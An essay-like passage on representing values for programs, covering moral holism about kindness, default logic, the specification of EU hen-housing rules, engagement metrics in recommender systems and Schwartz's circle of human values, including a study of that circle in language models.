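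Dancy's holism about reasons threatens the weaker claim. On this view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one setting may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. Its humour is often a reason to make it, and may be a stronger reason when the mood is too sombre. But if the remark would also be offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs.

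Suppose someone brings coffee to a tired torturer. If the coffee keeps him going, the act is bad overall, but this only repeats the examiner's case. To test whether the kindness itself counts against the act, compare two people who bring him the same coffee with the same effects, one warmly and the other grudgingly, out of fear. If kindness always counted in favour of an act and nothing else differed, the warm act would be better, but it seems worse.

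Defenders of the weaker claim can reply that kindness isn't the only difference. The warm visitor appears not to care about the prisoner, and perhaps that indifference, rather than the kindness, makes the act worse. They could also deny that the act is kind by arguing that a torturer's comfort isn't worth promoting. That seems a stretch, since people describe some kindnesses as misplaced.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples do not involve ultimate reasons. Kindness might count in favour of an act only when it serves something deeper, such as well-being, and that deeper reason might always count in favour. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. This objection may preserve some universal principles, but not the principle that kindness always counts in favour of an act.

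It is also unclear whether holism covers kindness. A handout on Dancy from Harvard University presents holism as a thesis about non-normative properties, and being kind may be a normative one. Philosophers sympathetic to Dancy disagree about principles that link one moral concept to another. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept that the justice of an act always counts in its favour, but Dancy rejects even this.

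The examiner example therefore does not refute the weaker claim, but the torturer example does unless one of these replies works. Even if the claim is true, it is of little use to a program, because an act can be good in one respect and dreadful overall. A report that someone "did something good" may therefore be as misleading as the firm's report that it protected privacy.

### Recognising kindness from descriptions

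An argument that the philosopher John McDowell published in 1981 suggests that a program could not learn to recognise kindness from purely descriptive data, such as a record of who gave what to whom and what happened next. McDowell imagines an outsider to a community that has its own conception of some virtue. If the concept consisted of a description plus an evaluation, the outsider could learn to apply it to new cases from the description alone, without trying to make sense of what the community admires. McDowell thinks the outsider could not do this, and many philosophers have concluded that the concept has no such parts.

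One explanation of the outsider's failure is shapelessness, the thesis that no non-evaluative similarity unites the things that fall under an evaluative concept. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, making fun of someone who is easily hurt and forgetting to send a party invitation can all be cruel, whereas a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel".

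Elstein and Hurka accept that the outsider would fail, but they think this refutes only definitions whose descriptive part settles every case. Hilary Putnam argued that no definition could capture cruelty, because surgeons before anaesthesia caused great pain without being cruel, and someone who corrupts a gifted young person to ruin their talent may be cruel without causing obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty involves causing some evil, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. This definition handles both cases, but it won't help a program that has no information about what is evil. Roberts, who favours irreducibly thick concepts, agrees that McDowell's argument does not refute every definition of this type.

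Väyrynen questions whether shapelessness has anything to do with evaluation. It may be impossible to say what all instances of pain have in common, across all sentient creatures, without using the concept of pain, and "pain" is plausibly a descriptive word. In *Shapelessness in Context*, he argues that more general factors explain why other descriptions seem unable to capture what evaluative words apply to. If he is right, a program would have much the same trouble with many ordinary words as it has with kindness.

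Shapelessness also would not show that value follows no rules. Graham Oddie uses a small model of value to argue that holism and shapelessness are both compatible with codifying value. He grants that the real structure of value may be much messier than his model.

People's verdicts on past cases are evaluative data, so giving them to the program changes the problem. If the program then matched the community's verdicts on new cases using only descriptive similarities, that would be evidence against shapelessness. But a high score alone would not show which similarities it used, and a program trained on what people write about kindness may have picked up evaluative ones too.

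### Rules with exceptions

If kind acts are usually but not always good, a program needs to represent rules with exceptions. Raymond Reiter's default logic does this by adding default rules to an ordinary logical theory. The philosopher John Horty has used it to build an account of reasons. According to a review of his book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the program looks for an "extension", a set of conclusions that follows as many of the defaults as it consistently can and includes only what logic and the defaults support.

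In default inheritance, a conclusion about a general class passes down to narrower classes unless a more specific rule defeats it. Here is a small theory about the coffee, with ⇒ for "normally":

1. KindToTorturer ⊑ Kind. Any kindness to a torturer at work is a kind act. This rule is strict.
2. Kind ⇒ Good. Kind acts are normally good overall.
3. KindToTorturer ⇒ ¬Good. Kindnesses to torturers at work are normally not good overall.
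4. KindToTorturer ⊓ FreesPrisoner ⇒ Good. Such kindnesses are normally good if they let a prisoner escape.

Suppose we give the program only the premise that bringing the coffee was kind. Rule 2 applies, nothing opposes it, and the program concludes that the act was good. We then add that the man was a torturer at work. Rules 2 and 3 now support opposite conclusions, so there are two extensions, one in which the act is good and one in which it isn't. By rule 1, kindness to a torturer is more specific than kindness, so the program selects the extension that follows rule 3 and withdraws its earlier conclusion. If we also add that the prisoner escaped during the coffee break, rule 4 applies, which is more specific still, and the conclusion that the act was good returns.

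The table compares these results with what happens if every "normally" becomes "always".

| What the program knows | With strict rules | With defaults |
|---|---|---|
| The act was kind | Good | Good |
| The man was also a torturer at work | Contradiction | Not good |
| The prisoner also escaped | Contradiction | Good |

In strict logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. In the strict version, "good" therefore remains a conclusion after the facts about the torturer are added, and the result is a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the strict version is no longer useful. Default logic avoids this by giving up monotonicity.

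The example also bears on Dancy's wider view, moral particularism, which denies that morality depends on principles. Kindness counts in favour of the act in some settings but not in others, yet four lines capture the whole pattern. Philosophers who believe in moral principles likewise argue that holism in general is compatible with them. Dancy has replied that even if such principles existed, holism would make them "cosmic accidents". A particularist may also doubt that anybody could list every exception. The offensive joke needs a further device, because the offence cancels a reason without creating an opposite one. Horty's account handles this by letting one default remove another from consideration.

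A default supports fewer inferences than strict subsumption. If every kind act were good, a program could infer that an act that isn't good isn't kind. The default doesn't support that inference, and the examiner's decision shows why it shouldn't. Conclusions about a category also no longer reliably apply to its subcategories. For example, kindness is normally good, but kindness to a torturer, though always a form of kindness, normally isn't.

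Preferring the more specific rule also resolves only some conflicts. If kind acts are normally good and lies normally aren't, a kind lie produces two extensions, one in which it is good and one in which it isn't, and neither rule is more specific than the other. The program must either suspend judgement or rank the rules by importance, and ordering concepts by generality does not provide that ranking.

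It is also hard to say how reliable a default is. Väyrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that claims about what is normal do not imply any definite degree of generality. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is an acceptable generalisation, although most mosquitoes don't carry it. Likewise, a program can't infer from the rule "kind acts are normally good" how often a kind act will not be good.

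Defaults also make omissions more dangerous. Under strict subsumption, true axioms and true facts never yield a false conclusion, even if other facts are missing. Under the default rules, a program given the fact about the coffee but not the one about the torturer concludes that the act was good. The firm that sold encrypted data could exploit this. If an auditor's program had a default rule that firms encrypting their customers' data keep their privacy promises, it would clear the firm until someone entered the sale.

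## Turning animal welfare into rules for hen housing

Inspectors often check compliance with rules because they cannot check values directly. A farm inspector can measure a hen's cage much more easily than the hen's welfare, so European law on egg farming consists largely of dimensions. Someone has to translate welfare into those dimensions, and the inspector's report is useful only if it supports some conclusion about welfare.

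### From welfare to square centimetres

The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which Ibo van de Poel applied his values hierarchy to chicken husbandry. Part of the hierarchy looks like this:

```
                     animal welfare
                    /              \
        enough living space     laying nests
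           /            \
  at least 450 cm²    40 cm height over at
  of floor per hen    least 65% of the area
```

The figures match those in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 88/166/EEC* (1988), which applied them to new battery cages from 1988 and to all battery cages from 1995. An area of 450 cm² per hen is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper.

As with privacy, each lower item makes the one above it more specific and is pursued for the sake of it. The farmer gives the hen 450 cm² so that she has enough living space, and gives her enough living space so that she fares well.

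Here too, the specific rule can't be deduced from the general value alone. "Animal welfare matters" implies a minimum space per hen only with a further premise about how much space hens need, and the law has changed on that point. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) raised the minimum space per hen in battery cages, which it calls unenriched cages, then banned those cages from 2012. It also set rules for two other kinds of housing.

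| Housing | Minimum space per hen | Some other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cage, 1988 directive | 450 cm² | 40 cm high over 65% of the area |
| Unenriched cage, 1999 directive | 550 cm² | 40 cm high over 65% of the area |
| Enriched cage, 1999 directive | 750 cm², including 600 cm² usable | A nest, litter and 15 cm of perch per hen |
| Cage-free system, 1999 directive | About 1,111 cm² usable (nine hens per m²) | A nest for every seven hens, litter and 15 cm of perch per hen |

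The rules may soon change again. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), a leaked draft would give existing cage farms 12 years to convert, and the European Commission is due to present its proposal on 9 December 2026. Enriched cages held about 135.2 million hens in 2025, or 34.5% of the EU flock.

Hens needed no more space in 2003 than in 1988. Scientific opinion changed, but the legal space minimums also reflect other values. The preamble to the 1999 directive calls for a balance between welfare, health, economic, social and environmental considerations.

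Inferring a value from a requirement isn't deductive either, because a requirement may serve several goals. The preamble to the 1988 directive states that differing national laws distort competition between egg producers. A common minimum of 300 cm² would also have removed this distortion, so the directive's figure alone doesn't show that it was meant to protect hens.

In slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes specification from "conceptualization", which clarifies what a value means in general. The Delft institute's account of the lecture suggests adding conceptions to the hierarchy as a fourth level, between values and norms. This would help with hens because people disagree about what welfare is. *A framework for a comprehensive animal welfare label* (Tuyttens, Lawrence and Mullan, 2025) notes that definitions have come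 to emphasise how animals feel, including whether they have positive experiences. Housing that only prevents disease and injury might satisfy an older definition but not a newer one.

The audience at the lecture also asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. A designer can therefore specify every norm carefully for something that should not be designed.

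### Richardson's definition of specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson gave a stricter definition of specification in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). According to Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, one norm specifies another if three conditions hold:

1. Everything that satisfies the absolute counterpart of the specific norm also satisfies the absolute counterpart of the general norm.
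2. The specific norm adds substantive clauses about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Creating an exception or rearranging the norm's logical form is not enough.
3. The added clauses are relevant to the general norm.

A norm's absolute counterpart is the same norm without qualifications such as "generally". Richardson needs absolute counterparts because a norm with unstated exceptions does not specify a definite set of acts. Without the qualifications, condition 1 is subsumption.

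Subsumption alone would allow specifications with irrelevant requirements. For example, "give hens enough space and paint the shed green" passes condition 1 because everyone who does both gives hens enough space. It fails condition 3 because the colour of the shed has nothing to do with space. A description-logic program could verify the subsumption but not the relevance, since it treats GreenShed as a set like any other.

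Condition 1 can also be hard to meet. "Give each hen at least 450 cm²" specifies "give each hen enough space" only if 450 cm² is enough. We could guarantee the subsumption by repeating the general norm inside the specific one: "give each hen enough space by providing at least 450 cm²". *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), a paper on medical ethics, recommends this kind of wording for technical accuracy. But the two versions put the inspector in different positions:

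- AtLeast450 ⊑ EnoughSpace. The inspector can check the left-hand side with a tape measure, but the axiom may be false.
- AtLeast450 ⊓ EnoughSpace ⊑ EnoughSpace. The axiom is a logical truth, but the inspector can't tell whether a cage belongs on the left-hand side without already knowing whether its space is enough.

Even specifications that meet all three conditions may be incompatible. Suppose that an enriched cage with 750 cm² per hen and a barn with nine hens per square metre both provide enough space. "Provide the space in enriched cages" and "provide the space in barns" then both specify the general norm, since each adds a relevant clause about how to provide the space, but a farmer cannot follow both for the same hen. Disagreement about how much space is enough adds further possible specifications.

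The 1999 directive left the choice of system to the member states. Furlan argues that specification needs a method for comparing rival specifications, and that its supporters have not yet fully developed one.

### Specification, deduction and balancing in medical ethics

Richardson's idea became popular in medical ethics, where general principles often conflict. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress group these principles under respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (providing benefits) and justice. Respect for autonomy conflicts with beneficence, for example, when a patient refuses a treatment that would help.

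Someone who applied both principles deductively, without exceptions, would derive a contradiction. Someone who balances them avoids this by judging which matters more in each case, but Richardson considers intuitive balancing arbitrary. Specification revises the principles instead. In Furlan's example, the principle of autonomy gains a clause about whether the patient is competent, and beneficence gains one about how large and certain the benefit is. Beauchamp and Childress adopted specification in later editions of their textbook, but they still balance principles when a conflict remains.

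*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* defends balancing against specification. In one of its examples, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood products that their child needs. Beauchamp's revised rule requires respect for a parent's refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates the child's rights. The paper notes that the "unless" clause looks like the kind of exception that Richardson's definition excludes. The revised rule also seems to fail condition 1, since a hospital that overrides a neglectful refusal complies with the revised rule but not with the original one.

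More generally, if no available act complies with both of two norms, then none complies with narrower versions of both, because each narrower version allows only some of the acts that the original did. Narrowing can help people find an act that satisfies both norms only if one is already available.

Revising a norm can avoid a real conflict by making the norm no longer apply to the case. If "Respect patients' refusals" becomes "Respect the refusals of competent patients", it no longer applies to a patient who isn't competent. The original norm still subsumes the revised one, since respecting a competent patient's refusal is a way of respecting a patient's refusal, but the revised norm protects fewer people. Furlan similarly objects that Richardson wants specification both to preserve a norm's content and to change it.

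Some proposed specifications fail condition 1 for a simpler reason. Beauchamp and Childress offer "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. But a patient might change their mind and then lose the capacity to decide without ever updating the directive. Following it would then not respect the patient's autonomy. Richardson himself criticised this example, pointing out that connecting advance directives with autonomy takes a fairly complex argument.

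The paper's main complaint is that a finished rule hides the values behind it, which people usually had to balance to write the rule. Richardson similarly thinks that balancing tends to mask the real reasons and provides "an excuse for laziness". Both complaints seem fair against people who don't record their reasoning. European directives partly address these complaints by giving reasons in their preambles, which is how we know that the 450 cm² rule was also about competition.

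The contrast with deduction may be smaller than Richardson suggests. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, argues that a sufficiently developed account of specification looks much like deduction in legal theory. Once the law requires 450 cm² per hen, it follows that a cage with 430 cm² per hen is illegal. The hard part is choosing the rule. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that both specification and balancing require a theory of what is good for people, which Beauchamp and Childress don't have. Similarly, choosing a sensible minimum area requires a view about what is good for a hen.

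### Whether rules can capture moral knowledge

Moral particularists have a deeper objection, that no finite set of rules fully captures how moral properties depend on non-moral ones. Furlan calls this the uncodifiability thesis. It draws on John McDowell, whose argument about the outsider appeared in the discussion of kindness. McDowell also thought that mechanically applying any code of virtue, however subtle, would eventually seem wrong in some cases.

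Furlan argues that non-moral facts can combine in potentially infinitely many ways, and that a finite principle cannot allow for all of them. This is unconvincing as it stands, because a finite rule such as "at least 450 cm² per hen" covers infinitely many possible cages. The argument works only if the exceptions to moral rules follow no finite pattern.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that the cases a moral word applies to must share a pattern, because people who learn the word from examples can apply it to new cases. Furlan replies that patterns can have exceptions. Almost all crows are black, but the next one might be white. If moral patterns are like this, they support default rules but not strict subsumptions.

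Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp instead respond that all principles are somewhat indeterminate and take judgement to apply, so people who believe in principles can accept the uncodifiability thesis. This seems a reasonable answer for doctors, but it is less helpful to someone writing axioms for a program, because the axioms leave out that judgement.

Furlan also objects on practical grounds that complete specification would produce something like the 70,000-page US tax code. Whenever two rules conflicted, someone would have to write another. But regulators can draw some sound conclusions about welfare without specifying it completely. For example, they can conclude that a hen without water fares badly, even if it is hard to say what faring well consists in.

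### Hens that fare badly in legal cages

Hens in cages that comply with the area rule do not necessarily fare well. From 1995, every battery cage in the European Community had to provide at least 450 cm² per hen. In the preamble to the 1999 directive, the Council of the European Union cites a Commission report that found the welfare of hens inadequate in the battery cages then in use. The report concluded that such cages could not meet some of the hens' needs, so stricter compliance with the law would not have solved the problem.

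Even with better housing rules, we couldn't safely infer that hens have good welfare because their housing complies. Tuyttens and colleagues distinguish the potential welfare a housing system allows from the actual welfare of the animals in it. Actual welfare can vary widely between farms with the same system because it also depends on the animals and the people who look after them.

Some housing improvements also increase the risk of injury. *Understanding the Causes of Keel Bone Damage and Its Effects*, a review of damage to hens' breastbones, reports that cage-free systems let hens behave more naturally but increase the risk of this damage, which can be painful. Perches serve a behavioural need, but *Development of an Ex Vivo Protocol to Model Bone Fracture* cites evidence that they increase the prevalence of fractures by 10–34%. A farmer who installs the required perches may therefore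 have more injured hens. *Keel bone fractures in Danish laying hens* (Thøfner, Dahl and Christensen, 2021) mentions reports from several countries of fracture rates above 80% in some housing systems.

A minimum standard supports an inference in the opposite direction. If a hen needs at least 450 cm² to fare well, then FaresWell ⊑ AtLeast450. An inspector who finds a hen with 400 cm² can conclude that it isn't faring well, but can't tell from the area alone whether a hen with 500 cm² is. Van de Poel's diagram puts the area requirement below welfare because people adopt it for the sake of welfare. In the subsumption ordering, the requirement is above welfare because it covers more hens, so a program that read the diagram's lines as subsumptions would reverse this relation.

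Tuyttens and colleagues propose a welfare label that uses housing in roughly this way. Housing, breeding and management would set the maximum number of stars that a product could earn. Inspectors at the slaughterhouse would then look for signs of poor welfare, such as damaged tails in pigs. A producer could lose stars for bad results but could not gain any for good ones. Results would also affect the price. In one illustration, products with one star would sell for 10% to 30% more than those with none, depending on the condition of the animals. This would give farmers a reason to keep improving welfare after they had met the housing rules.

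Examining the animals still doesn't measure welfare completely. The practical measures mostly detect injury and disease, and reveal little about whether an animal had a good life. According to Tuyttens and colleagues, this gives intensive farms an advantage, because they provide more physical safeguards but fewer opportunities for positive experiences.

### From meaningful connection to quarterly revenue

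Values can also get lost when several institutions each measure what they get from the others. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommender system, which chooses what to show the user, represents this desire as engagement metrics. The company measures it as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue.

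None of these steps is a subsumption. Someone who scrolls compulsively and talks to nobody counts as engaged, so engagement isn't sufficient for connection. Much engagement isn't necessary either, since two friends might use the platform briefly to arrange a dinner. A minimum area, by contrast, is at least plausibly necessary for a hen's welfare. An investor can't tell from rising revenue whether anybody feels more connected.

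The rule gives farmers no reason to provide more than the minimum area. A recommender system that maximises engagement has no such limit, and Edelman and colleagues argue that it can trap people in compulsive scrolling that erodes their deeper goals.

They partly blame representing values as preferences, because a preference ordering records that someone chose to scroll but not why. They propose "thick models of value", named after thick concepts, to preserve more of this information as it passes between institutions. Such a model might represent what people think makes a relationship authentic, so a system would be less likely to mistake scrolling for connection. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical". Their social media example illustrates the loss of information but doesn't measure how much each step contributes to it.

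## Schwartz's circle of basic human values

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, among the most widely used theories of how values fit together, is based on patterns in what people say matters to them. In the theory, broad values contain narrower ones, and all of them lie on a circle. Most of the evidence for the nesting consists of correlations, which do not establish subsumption, even though the nesting looks like a taxonomy that a program could reason over.

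### Ten values, then nineteen

Schwartz defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derived them from three needs that all people share: their biological needs, the need to coordinate with each other, and the need for their groups to survive and do well. He published a list of ten basic values in 1992.

He ordered the values by whether people can pursue them in the same action. Defying authority, for example, suits both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Self-direction is therefore next to stimulation and far from conformity:

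```
     SELF-TRANSCENDENCE              OPENNESS TO CHANGE

              universalism      self-direction
        benevolence                  stimulation

      conformity                        hedonism
      tradition
                                     achievement
                 security      power

        CONSERVATION                 SELF-ENHANCEMENT
```

The capitals mark four higher-order groups, each opposite the one it tends to conflict with. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values by splitting six of the original ten and adding two, face and humility.

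| Group | Value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Unchanged |
| Openness to change / self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure | Unchanged |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Unchanged |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status and control | Dominance; resources |
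| Self-enhancement / conservation | Face (new) | Protecting one's public image | Face |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping cultural and religious customs | Unchanged |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation / self-transcendence | Humility (new) | Recognising one's own insignificance | Humility |
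| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

### From ratings to a map

To test the refined theory, Schwartz and his co-authors surveyed 6,059 people, most of them students, in ten countries. The questionnaire contained 57 one-sentence portraits of people with different goals, such as being loyal to those close to them. Respondents rated how much each person was like them, and the researchers inferred respondents' values from these ratings. Some people rate everything highly, so the researchers measured each respondent's priorities by comparing their ratings with their own average.

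Multidimensional scaling turns such ratings into a map:

1. For every pair of portraits, the program calculates the correlation *r* between their ratings across respondents.
2. It converts the correlations into distances. If the ratings are on a standardised scale, the distance between two portraits is proportional to √(1 − *r*), so portraits with perfectly correlated ratings are at the same point.
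3. It places the portraits on a flat map so that the order of the distances, from shortest to longest, matches the data as closely as possible.
4. The researchers draw boundaries around the portraits that belong to each value.

Suppose each of four values is uncorrelated with two of the others and perfectly negatively correlated with the third. The distances between them are then 1 and √2, the side and diagonal of a square. The values form a ring even though the program contains no instruction to produce one.

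Researchers have more discretion with real data. Schwartz and colleagues started the program from positions based on their theoretical circle, although a standard alternative gave very similar results. They also let the boundaries bend. In 12 of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own region. The order mostly matched the theory, but benevolence and universalism had largely swapped places in every sample. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) also reports a circle among 532 respondents, with some features particular to China.

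Some items have no stable place in the circle. The original survey counted health as part of personal security, but in 45% of 255 earlier samples it lay far from the other security items. Placing health under security, as D2VBench does, may be a reasonable definition, but we can't assume that the people who care about health are the ones who care about security.

### Why neighbours are not kinds of each other

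Two values are close on the map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. Schwartz explains this by shared motivation. Achievement is near power, for example, because people may seek success to gain admiration and influence. But a pianist who wins a competition has achieved something without controlling anybody, so achievement is not a kind of power.

Distance on the circle is also symmetric, whereas subsumption usually runs in only one direction. Achievement is exactly as far from power as power is from achievement. If a program treated each value as a kind of the next one clockwise, it would infer that self-direction is a kind of stimulation, stimulation a kind of hedonism, and so on back to self-direction. By transitivity, every value would be a kind of every other, and merging synonyms would leave a single value.

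Opposite values are logically compatible. A donor who pays for a hospital on condition that it bears her name may be pursuing both universalism and power. As with kindness and honesty, declaring the two values mutually exclusive would make a program treat her donation as a contradiction. Schwartz claims only that people everywhere experience conflict between opposing values, and people feel torn between two values only if they care about both. Distance on the map is also an inexact guide to the strength of the conflict, since the most distant values don't necessarily conflict most.

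### Values with two parents

A circle can still contain a hierarchy. We can cut a colour wheel into four arcs and cut each of those into narrower ones, even though the colours blend at every cut. Schwartz made the same comparison with colours, and in 1992 he called his division of the circle "arbitrary". His hierarchy isn't a tree, because in a tree every narrow arc would lie inside one broad arc, and hedonism, face and humility lie across the boundaries between the four groups.

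That doesn't rule out subsumption, but "between two groups" can mean two different things:

- Face ⊑ SelfEnhancement ⊓ Conservation. Protecting one's public image belongs to both groups. This fits the definition of face, which mentions both power and security.
- Humility ⊑ SelfTranscendence ⊔ Conservation. Each case of humility belongs to at least one of the groups. This fits the explanation that people may give up self-interest either out of concern for others or to comply with social expectations.

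If an engineer lists both groups as parents of humility, the program will treat every case of humility as belonging to both. Someone who plays down their own work so that a nervous colleague gets the credit would then also count as upholding the social order.

The links between the 19 values and the original ten mostly look like subsumptions. Caring for people one is close to is a way of promoting their welfare, so caring falls under benevolence. The links to the four groups are less certain. Schwartz and colleagues describe conservation values as emphasising self-restriction, order and avoiding change, but a refugee who flees a war pursues personal security by changing almost everything about their life.

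We could keep the subsumption valid by defining conservation as the union of the values in the group. The refugee's flight would then count as conservation, but a program could no longer infer from this that the refugee was avoiding change.

### Testing the nesting with factor analysis

Psychologists test the nesting with confirmatory factor analysis. They assume a few hidden factors, specify which of people's answers each one influences, and check how well this model reproduces the observed correlations between answers. In a nested model, broad factors influence narrower ones, which influence the answers.

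The CFI and the RMSEA are two common measures of fit. Researchers often treat a CFI above .90 and an RMSEA below .06 as reasonable. Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values separately and then as parts of the original ten. *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) was the first study to test all three levels together.

| Model | Respondents | CFI | RMSEA |
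|---|---|---|---|
| 19 separate values | 3,261 | .915 | .040 |
| 19 separate values | 2,798 | .892 | .052 |
| 19 within ten | 3,261 | .886 | .043 |
| 19 within ten | 2,798 | .860 | .056 |
| All three levels | The same 3,261 | .884 | .055 |

The group of 2,798 used a different rating scale and had many missing answers. None of the nested models reaches a CFI of .90. Both teams accepted them anyway because the CFI tends to fall in very complex models, even correct ones, and because the RMSEA was acceptable. These are fair reasons not to reject the nesting, but they aren't strong support for it.

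The models also needed some adjustment. Schwartz and colleagues dropped nine of the 57 portraits and moved another to a different value. Cieciuch and colleagues had to link achievement to openness to change, and conformity to self-transcendence, as well as linking each value to its own group. They correctly point out that a circular theory allows links between neighbours. But allowing these links makes the nesting harder to refute, and they did not test their model against a circle with no higher levels.

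The data do little to settle how values should be grouped, as the case of humility shows. Earlier questionnaires used items about humility to measure tradition. In the 2012 model, humility falls under conformity, while in the 2014 model it falls directly under both conservation and self-transcendence, with a stronger link to self-transcendence. The 2012 and 2014 models used data from the same respondents and had almost the same CFI, although the teams calculated it by different methods.

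Even a perfect fit would not establish subsumption, because a hidden factor only explains why ratings go together. For example, a love of winter sports might explain why the same people rate both skiing and hot chocolate highly, even though hot chocolate is not a winter sport.

### Whether people have the same acts in mind

A program that reasons about conduct also needs to know which acts fall under each value. Psychologists call these acts instantiations. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. Each person answered for four of 23 values.

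People in the same country rarely gave the same examples. Across all 23 values, only seven examples were given by at least half of the Brazilians who answered for that value, and the British also had seven. No example reached half in India, but the researchers found many of the Indian answers hard to interpret, partly because participants' English varied. A few examples differed greatly between countries. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians.

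These answers are only the ones that came to mind, and people might accept many more. A second study therefore gave students in Brazil and the UK a list of acts and asked them to match each with one of six values. For 86 of the 137 acts, participants in both countries reliably chose the value the researchers expected. For example, British students matched saving water with protecting the environment, although British participants in the first study had seldom mentioned saving water.

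The countries differed sharply on only five acts:

- For travelling, 84% of Brazilians chose pleasure and 75% of the British chose freedom.
- For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of the British chose freedom. In Schwartz's theory, self-discipline belongs to conformity and freedom to self-direction, on the other side of the circle.

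An act can fall under several values, but participants could choose only the most suitable one for each act. These results therefore don't show that Brazilians think travelling has nothing to do with freedom.

The matching results suggest that a shared list of acts is possible for many values, but the free answers show why people making promises should name the act. If two flatmates agree to "protect the environment", one may expect less flying and the other may expect somebody to take out the rubbish.

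Supporting a value also doesn't reliably predict support for specific forms of it. Gender equality is a kind of equality, but Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish respondents who valued equality more tended to support gender equality slightly less. In most other European countries, they tended to support it more. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued societal security were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, while valuing personal security was unrelated to that view. A program can't determine which of these patterns to expect if its only data is that someone values "security".

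### Car seats, chairs and furniture

If engineers build a taxonomy of values by asking people whether one value is a kind of another, the answers may not form a consistent hierarchy. This happens even with everyday objects. Many people accept that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture.

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested this with two groups of students. In the first experiment, 20 students judged whether objects belonged to narrower categories such as chair, bed and lamp, and whether both the objects and those categories were furniture. When students accepted the narrower category as furniture, 22% of their judgements followed the car-seat pattern. In the second, 22 students judged eight other sets of categories, such as vehicles and sports, and the figure was 21%. Hampton chose the objects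 to provoke such answers, so the percentages don't measure how common the pattern is in ordinary life.

One explanation is that words have several senses. Perhaps a car headlamp is a "lamp" in one sense, but only lamps in another sense are furniture. If so, people who kept to one sense should deny that a headlamp is either a lamp or furniture. Hampton checked this for the objects that divided opinion. Among people who didn't give the car-seat pattern, about as many put the object in both categories as in neither. He concluded that multiple senses and metaphors could explain at most about half of these objects.

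A chain of inferences can also fail because its steps use different relations. A violinist's elbow is part of the violinist, and the violinist is part of an orchestra, but the elbow isn't part of the orchestra. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann explain many apparent failures of transitivity this way. Their account doesn't obviously explain Hampton's results, because his participants judged category membership at every step.

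Hampton's explanation is that people hear "chairs are furniture" as "chairs are typically furniture". In the second experiment, he asked the students about the categories again after they had judged the counterexamples, and their answers didn't change. He thinks most of them would have denied that *all* chairs are furniture. If he is right, people's answers are default rules like those in the discussion of kindness, and an engineer who records them as strict subsumptions will get false conclusions.

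Borderline cases cause a different problem. In *Natural categories (1978)*, 30 students judged 540 pairs of items and categories, then judged them again in a later session. They agreed about clear cases, such as whether a chair is furniture. On borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers.

Hampton did not test value words, but Schwartz's materials contain a similar chain. The original survey used being "clean", meaning neat and tidy, as one measure of personal security. Alphabetising a bookshelf is a way of being tidy, and tidiness counts as security in the survey, but few people would say that alphabetising a bookshelf makes anyone safer.

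### The circle in language models

Researchers have also looked for Schwartz's circle in language models. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tried to change one value in a model and measured what happened to the others. Their dataset has 29,568 items, each pairing a social situation with an action that supports or violates some value. Four models rated the actions before and after being steered, for example towards security or away from hedonism. For each pair of values, the researchers calculated how closely the changes in ratings correlated across situations. A value's "tax" combines the sizes of its correlations with all the others, whether positive or negative.

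The values with the highest taxes were in adjacent parts of the circle and often included conformity, tradition and security. Chen and Shen conclude that their measure recovers Schwartz's circle. This goes further than the evidence, because two neighbouring values can both have high taxes without moving together, and the strongest links were often between values far apart on the circle.

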